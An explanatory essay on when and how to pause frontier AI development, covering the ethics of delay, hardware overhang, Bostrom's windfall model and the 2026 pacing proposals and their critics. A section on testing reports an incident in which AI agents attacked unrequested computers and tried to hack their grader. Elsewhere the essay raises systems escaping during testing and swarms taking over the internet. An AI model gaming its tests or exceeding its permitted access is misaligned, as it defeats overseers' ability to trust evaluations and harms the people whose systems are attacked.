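Unlike his 2026 version, Bostrom's 2003 version of the person-affecting view also counts people who will exist later, but he explains in a footnote why this makes almost no difference. Any choice that greatly affects the future also affects when couples conceive, and therefore which sperm fertilises which egg. Launching now and launching in ten years would eventually lead to entirely different populations. People born later on the fast path could not complain that the slow path would have been better for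 them, because on the slow path they would never have been born. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. The only exceptions Bostrom mentions are those who are already embryos or fetuses at the time of the choice.

The problem makes the person-affecting view hard to accept as a complete account of what matters. Suppose the fast path would leave later generations under a harsh dictatorship, with lives barely worth living, while the slow path would leave them free and happy. If people now alive would do equally well either way, the view gives no reason to prefer the slow path, even though the slow path seems obviously better.

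It is also difficult to treat new lives as neutral consistently. Suppose that adding a child with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse, and that adding the same child with an excellent life doesn't either. If "neither better nor worse" means "equally good", then the two outcomes are equally good, although the child would be better off with the excellent life. One way out is to say that worlds with different people cannot be compared so precisely. But then adding happy people might cancel out a real harm to existing people, because the overall result would no longer be clearly worse. Sotala and Gloor quote the philosopher Hilary Greaves, who says it is remarkably difficult to find an acceptable theory that treats new lives as neutral.

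The same standard also applies to earlier generations. Suppose people in 1900, with 40 years left on average, could have tried a treatment with a 10% chance of giving everyone 1,400 more years and a 90% chance of killing everyone. It would have raised their remaining life expectancy from 40 to 140 years, so on the person-affecting view they should have tried it. If they had, almost certainly nobody now alive would have been born.

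People alive now still matter. Someone who dies during a delay loses a life they already have and want to keep, whereas someone who never exists misses nothing. That is a good reason to give existing people extra weight, but less clearly a reason to give future people none.

### Deciding without knowing which view is right

Many people find several of these views partly right. One way to decide is to multiply the stakes under each view by the probability that the view is correct, then add up the results. If the stakes are measured in years of life, the impersonal view nearly always determines the result. In the example, eight billion people lose about 44 years each on the slow path, or some 360 billion years in total. If the galaxies could support 10²³ people for a billion years, the slow path also adds more than 10³¹ expected years of future life. A one-in-10¹⁹ chance that the impersonal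 view is correct would then be enough to favor the slow path.

It seems wrong to let such a small chance decide everything. We could instead measure each result as a share of the best that the view allows. On the person-affecting view, the best for people now alive is 1,400 years, so the slow path lowers the share by about 3 percentage points. On the impersonal view, it raises the share by 14 points. Someone using this measure should choose the fast path only if they were more than about 82% confident in the person-affecting view. But if they treated the gap between the two paths as equally important on both views, any confidence above 50% would be enough. There is no known neutral way to choose between these scales, and the choice can decide the result.

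In a moral parliament, each view gets delegates in proportion to a person's confidence in it, and the delegates bargain, which avoids putting all the views on one scale. Tomasik uses this model to describe his own altruistic values, giving 90% of the seats to preventing extreme suffering and 10% to other goods such as happiness, friendship and knowledge. Bargaining is most useful when delegates disagree about which things matter most, because each can give up something they care about less.

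The delegates could agree to a delay shorter than ten years. If AI risk fell by the same proportion each year, it would be about 23% after four years. Launching then would give people now alive about 983 years, slightly more than the fast path, and would raise civilisation's chance of survival from 70% to 77%. Both sides should prefer this to launching now. If the risk instead fell by 1.5 percentage points each year, any delay would leave people now alive worse off, and their delegates would want compensation, most obviously better medicine. If money and effort put into medicine cut the yearly death rate from 2.5% to 2%, people now alive would lose nothing by waiting the full ten years.

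Delegates concerned with suffering might accept either date in return for safeguards against creating minds that suffer. Sotala and Gloor recommend looking for such agreements, which reduce either extinction risk or suffering risk without increasing the other.

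## Going fast early and slow late

A year of delay can add a lot of safety at one stage of AI development and hardly any at another. At the wrong stage, it can make things worse, because unused computing power builds up and makes the later rise in AI capabilities more abrupt. So people who agree on how long a delay should last still have to decide when it should happen.

### How a pause can store up speed

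Chips and clever software can partly replace each other, so if chips accumulate before the right program exists, they create a hardware overhang. If that program needs a thousand chips and a million are available, a thousand copies could run on its first day.

According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom thought in 2014 that plentiful hardware would not only make the explosion faster but also make it harder for people to limit how much hardware an AI can reach. He granted that better hardware had also done good by making the internet possible, which helped people who worry about AI find one another. But he thought existing hardware was probably enough for such benefits. Kenzi Amodei objected that people in the 1800s probably felt they had enough machines too.

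A pause can also create an overhang. The forecasting model in *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) assumes that computing power for AI grows about 2.8-fold a year. If that continued through a two-year ban on training new models, the first developer to start again would have nearly eight times as much computing power as when the ban began. After a five-year ban, it would have about 170 times as much. The real surplus would probably be smaller, because companies that could not train better models would have less reason to buy chips, and a ban could cover chip production too.

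Bostrom adds in his 2026 paper that researchers may keep finding better algorithms during a pause, which would build up a second surplus. People would also miss the chance to get used to weaker AI first. If the pause lasted until superintelligence could run on home computers, nobody could enforce it any longer.

### OpenAI's case for an early start

OpenAI used the overhang as an argument for speed. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, published in February 2023, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that many people at the company thought the safest combination was for AGI (AI that is generally smarter than people) to arrive soon and then improve slowly. An early start would leave less unused computing power that could cause a sudden jump, and he thought it would make coordination easier. Slow improvement would give people time to learn by experiment how to make the systems safe.

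Going fast early to avoid an overhang works only if chips accumulate at much the same pace whatever AI companies do. If early success attracts money for more chip factories, going fast adds to the overhang.

The case for going fast early also depends on unused computing being the main cause of a fast rise. It may not be, because AI that does AI research can speed up progress even when every chip is busy. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. Chips had not piled up during a pause beforehand, so an early start has not guaranteed a slow rise.

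Finally, late safety work has to be worth much more than early work. A company that brings the start forward by three years and makes the rise one year longer trades three early years for one late one. Amodei thinks late years are far more useful. In his view, a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, whereas he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

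### Safety work before and after the system exists

Bostrom's phased model includes the same idea. In Phase 1, nobody can yet build the system that matters, and safety researchers make moderate progress by studying weaker systems and developing theory. Phase 2 begins when a developer could deploy the system but has not done so. Researchers can now examine the system itself, run it under tight restrictions and use its abilities to help with safety work. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" at this point, followed by diminishing returns as researchers use up the easiest ideas.

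He divides Phase 2 into four parts. Progress is very rapid for weeks or months, then fast for about another year. For several years after that, it is about as quick as in Phase 1, because the advantage of having the real system roughly cancels out the shortage of easy problems. Then it becomes very slow and stays that way.

With invented numbers, one can see why this tends to produce a short pause. In Bostrom's basic timing model, people should launch once AI risk falls below a threshold, and the threshold is lower when safety work is going faster. Here it changes at each stage:

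| Time since the system became ready | Yearly fall in AI risk | Keep waiting while risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| First 3 months | 90% | 1.0% |
| Next 12 months | 50% | 3.4% |
| Next 4 years | 10% | 19% |
| After that | 1% | 69% |

After 15 months, the threshold jumps from 3.4% to 19%. For any starting risk between about 12% and 66%, the best moment to launch is exactly then, because waiting was well worth it until that day and is not worth it afterwards. The last column shows the best wait if risk fell by a steady 10% a year instead:

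| AI risk when the system is ready | Best pause | Risk at launch | Best wait with steady progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 1% | None |
| 5% | 3 months | 2.8% | None |
| 20% | 15 months | 5.6% | 8 months |
| 50% | 15 months | 14% | 9.4 years |
| 80% | 3 years | 19% | 14 years |
| 95% | 4.7 years | 19% | 15 years |

Bostrom's own version also accounts for impatience, a better life after the launch, and the diminishing value of extra years of life. In that version, too, the best choice is often a pause of months or a few years.

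The best length of pause depends on the death rate. Bostrom worries that systems just short of superintelligence could raise that rate by spreading biological weapons or setting off a major war. If the yearly death rate doubled from 2.5% to 5%, the best pause would fall from three years to 15 months when the risk starts at 80%, but would stay the same when it starts at 50%. At the actual death rate of about 0.76%, the best pause is still 15 months for a starting risk of 20%, but more than five years for a starting risk of 50%.

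A windfall also narrows the gap between the best waits under the person-affecting and impersonal standards. With steady progress from a 50% risk and a background hazard of 0.1% a year, the best waits were 9.4 and 38 years, respectively. With the windfall, they are 15 months and about seven years.

But nobody has measured the windfall, and the model makes two assumptions that already look doubtful. The first is that a finished system does no harm until its developers launch it, although thieves could steal it or it could escape during testing. The second is that the launch happens at a clear moment. Bostrom concedes that there may only be a series of small advances and releases. A company that uses a new AI model to design the next one has in a sense already launched that model, even if no customer ever sees it.

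### Hurrying in order to pause

Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly and then be ready to slow down before deploying it. If safety work goes faster once the system exists, building it sooner leaves more time to do that work when it is most productive.

Suppose that by default the system is five years away. A launch today would carry a 50% risk, which falls by 10% a year until the system exists and then follows the windfall schedule. Each cell gives the life expectancy of people now alive, then the chance that the launch succeeds:

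| | Launch as soon as it is ready | Pause for 15 months first |
|---|---|---|
| System ready now | 700 years, 50% | 1,167 years, 86% |
| System ready in five years | 875 years, 70% | 1,104 years, 92% |

People now alive do best if developers hurry and then pause, and worst if developers hurry and don't pause later. If a pause is equally likely whether or not developers hurry, hurrying is better only when the chance of a pause is above about 73%. Competition makes it hard to justify being that confident of a pause, since the leading developer may have a rival a few weeks behind.

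Someone who cares most about humanity's survival should prefer the slower approach in either case. People now alive should prefer it too if we use the 0.76% death rate, because they could expect 1,230 years of life from the slower approach with a pause, compared with 1,193 from the faster one. The case for pausing late is therefore much stronger than the case for hurrying early. Bostrom thinks that a small change in the length of the pause probably matters more than an equally small change in the arrival date, and that the arrival date is harder to influence.

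### A policy instead of a date

In the phased model, the decision-maker already knows how dangerous the system is. Bostrom then drops that assumption. The system's initial risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Safety work lowers the actual risk, and the developers test the system each time that risk has fallen by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk fails the test 30% of the time.

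The average risk at the first test is 40%. A pass lowers the estimate to about 24%, and a failure raises it to about 64%. Developers who pass can launch sooner than they could have justified without a test, and developers who fail should keep working. So the best plan is to let the test results determine when to launch, which may be after a few months or after many years. In Bostrom's results, testing sometimes shortens the expected wait and sometimes lowers the risk at launch. The overall gain is small, partly because he assumes infrequent, crude tests.

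Tests are much better at catching terrible systems than at certifying good ones. A system with a 95% risk passes only 5% of the time. But a system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80%, so a pass does little to distinguish them.

Tests also become less frequent as progress slows. On the invented schedule, the first test comes after five weeks and the fifth after about a year. Once risk is falling by only 1% a year, the next test is 22 years away. Real testers could try again without waiting for the system to improve, but Bostrom's assumption is somewhat reasonable, since people learn how to test a system partly by working on it.

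A system that can cheat on its tests is a more serious problem. Amodei describes an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. If dangerous systems pass a safety test as often as safe ones, passing is no evidence that a system is safe. Even a genuine failure helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on it.

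### Three ways to pause, and how they fail

Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer slows down on its own and gives up some of its lead. This needs no new regulator and is unlikely to become permanent, because it ends when a competitor catches up. If the danger is obvious by then, the competitor may agree to stop too. But the pause can last only as long as the lead, which he estimates at a few months, and the example above required a 15-month pause.

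A government moratorium can last longer, even too long, which he thinks is more likely if a mass movement against AI brings it about than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. If the moratorium exempts national security, the work may move to the military, which is less open and perhaps less skilled at alignment. A law could instead allow deployment once a system meets a safety standard. He considers that better in theory but doubts that anyone can write the standard precisely enough.

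An international prohibition could cover military projects as well. Strict enforcement would stop AI development everywhere, so the ban could become permanent, and the body that enforced it might become oppressive. If enforcement were weak, development would continue in secret or in the least cooperative countries. Bostrom sees more promise in a smaller, temporary pause. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced when dangerous systems were close, both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle.

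If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. A pause can also be hard to end. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who intends to get into cold water, but not just yet. The people with power over the launch will usually be neither very old nor very sick, so they may have good personal reasons to wait longer each time a new launch date arrives.

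His list of failures is long, but he gives no probabilities, and some of the failures exclude each other. The same moratorium cannot both change nothing and permanently end AI. He also notes that a failed campaign for a pause could still do some good, for example by getting more money for safety research.

### The proposals of 2026

In June, the Anthropic Institute argued in *When AI builds itself* that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" (quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the institute wanted a global mechanism that outsiders could verify, ready before AI can build its own successors. Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint—Recursive self-improvement* (2026) reprints the institute's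 promise to help build the systems that a credible pause would require. The institute is asking for the means to pause late without committing to a pause, and those means would be useful even to someone who thinks no pause is needed yet.

In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Dario Amodei each published an essay on the subject. Amodei's call for companies to slow down went further than the June report. His reasons were the faster progress since the summer and the incident with the swarm of agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. Under his plan, companies would first give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Democratic countries would next agree on limits to the pace of progress, and their governments would then seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to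 giving evaluators that access.

The main proposal in Amodei's November essay is a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future models (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). A government agency could lengthen the period. Anthropic itself will wait 14 days as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this wait could grow over time.

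Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company mainly wanted to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident prompted the delay.

A waiting period needs rules that companies cannot easily get round. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each version of a model, then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed number of days, perhaps 10 at first and 90 later. Longer waits might be needed because some problems, such as those involving swarms of AIs or long tasks, take time to show up. Training may continue during the wait, because stopping it would give developers a reason to submit fewer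 versions for testing and would let better algorithms pile up unused.

### How much time the waits would buy

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the effect of waiting after each new AI model, using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group that studies how AI may develop. In their forecast, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and both delays are much shorter than that.

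The delay is modest because research continues with the previous model. If a new model makes research g times as fast, waiting W days to use it delays research by W × (1 − 1/g) days. A 60-day wait causes a 30-day delay if the new model doubles the speed of research, and a 10-day delay if it increases the speed by 20%.

Waits between generations matter more as the explosion speeds up. In the earlier series of 12, 6, 3 months and so on, every generation arrives within two years. If each generation also has to wait two months before it can work on the next, ten generations take about 44 months, and each further one adds at least two more, so the machines can no longer improve themselves arbitrarily fast. Amodei presumably means this when he compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The limit is weaker in practice, because older models can do some of the work during the wait and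 developers could make fewer but larger jumps.

The AI Futures Project estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days on every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four.

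The six-week training delay would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both claims can be right, because a company that trains its next model late may lose much of its commercial lead without slowing the technology as a whole by much. If its researchers keep working during the delay, the late model benefits from better methods.

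All these figures depend on how fast AI research speeds up, which is disputed. In November, ronbodkin changed the AI Futures Project's assumption about how quickly AI learns to tell whether a better test score reflects a real improvement. AI may learn this slowly, because it is hard to measure and therefore hard to train. In the model, AI that outperforms top experts arrives in June 2027 if learning is fast and in February 2029 if it is slow. This 20-month difference is nearly five times the delay that Gould and Bostock expect from a 60-day wait.

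### What the critics disagree about

Lifland welcomes the waiting period but wants much more. The AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, America would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence, even with AI doing much of the research. Making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China.

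This disagreement with Amodei is mostly about facts. Both sides want the risk to be very small, but they expect different results from a year of safety work. On the windfall schedule, two years would cut a 50% risk to 13%, which is a large improvement but still not a very small risk. Even if safety work never cut the remaining risk by less than 10% a year, getting down to 1% would take about 26 years. Amodei's hopes require a much lower starting risk or a much bigger windfall. Someone who expects no windfall has reason to want a long delay under either moral standard.

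Häggström and Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, want the companies to stop. Häggström compares Amodei to a driver going 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow to 85. He supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's models will lead to a system that nobody can stop. Six waits of 14 days would then delay that system by at most 84 days, and only if all progress stopped during each wait.

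In his November essay, Amodei relies on both factual claims and values to answer such demands. He calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible, which is a prediction about what other companies and governments would do. He also calls it undesirable, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and the benefits are so great. How much to risk for those goals is a question of values. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely, so evidence could in principle settle much of his dispute with Häggström.

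Häggström holds that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay this, whatever competitors do. If Anthropic stopped and a rival took its place, leaving the danger unchanged, someone who judges actions only by their results would see no reason for Anthropic to stop, but on Häggström's principle it should stop anyway. He also supports a strategy called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", which relies partly on the factual claim that a company's decision to stop would alarm people enough to change what others do. The writer Scott Alexander has argued against the strategy, and Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin have criticised his argument.

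Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, attacks the idea that Anthropic makes the industry safer by leading the field and setting a good example. Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. A good enough example might justify that, but Mowshowitz finds Anthropic's best practices woefully inadequate. He agrees with Amodei that federal rules should be a minimum that states can exceed, and that America is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions.

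Other critics distrust Anthropic itself. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, mocked its June report for warning that self-improving AI could end humanity while the company raced ahead, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself asks rivals to slow down*. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, said that Anthropic did not really want to pause and was preparing for its stock market debut. The company did go public in November, and it has since announced a delay that was to its disadvantage. Neither fact shows what it would do if its rivals agreed to a long pause. Some opponents of any slowdown worry instead that a company that keeps its best model for its own research will gain too much power over everyone else. They would rather make the tools of self-improvement widely available, which would spread that power but also increase the number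 of people who could start an intelligence explosion.
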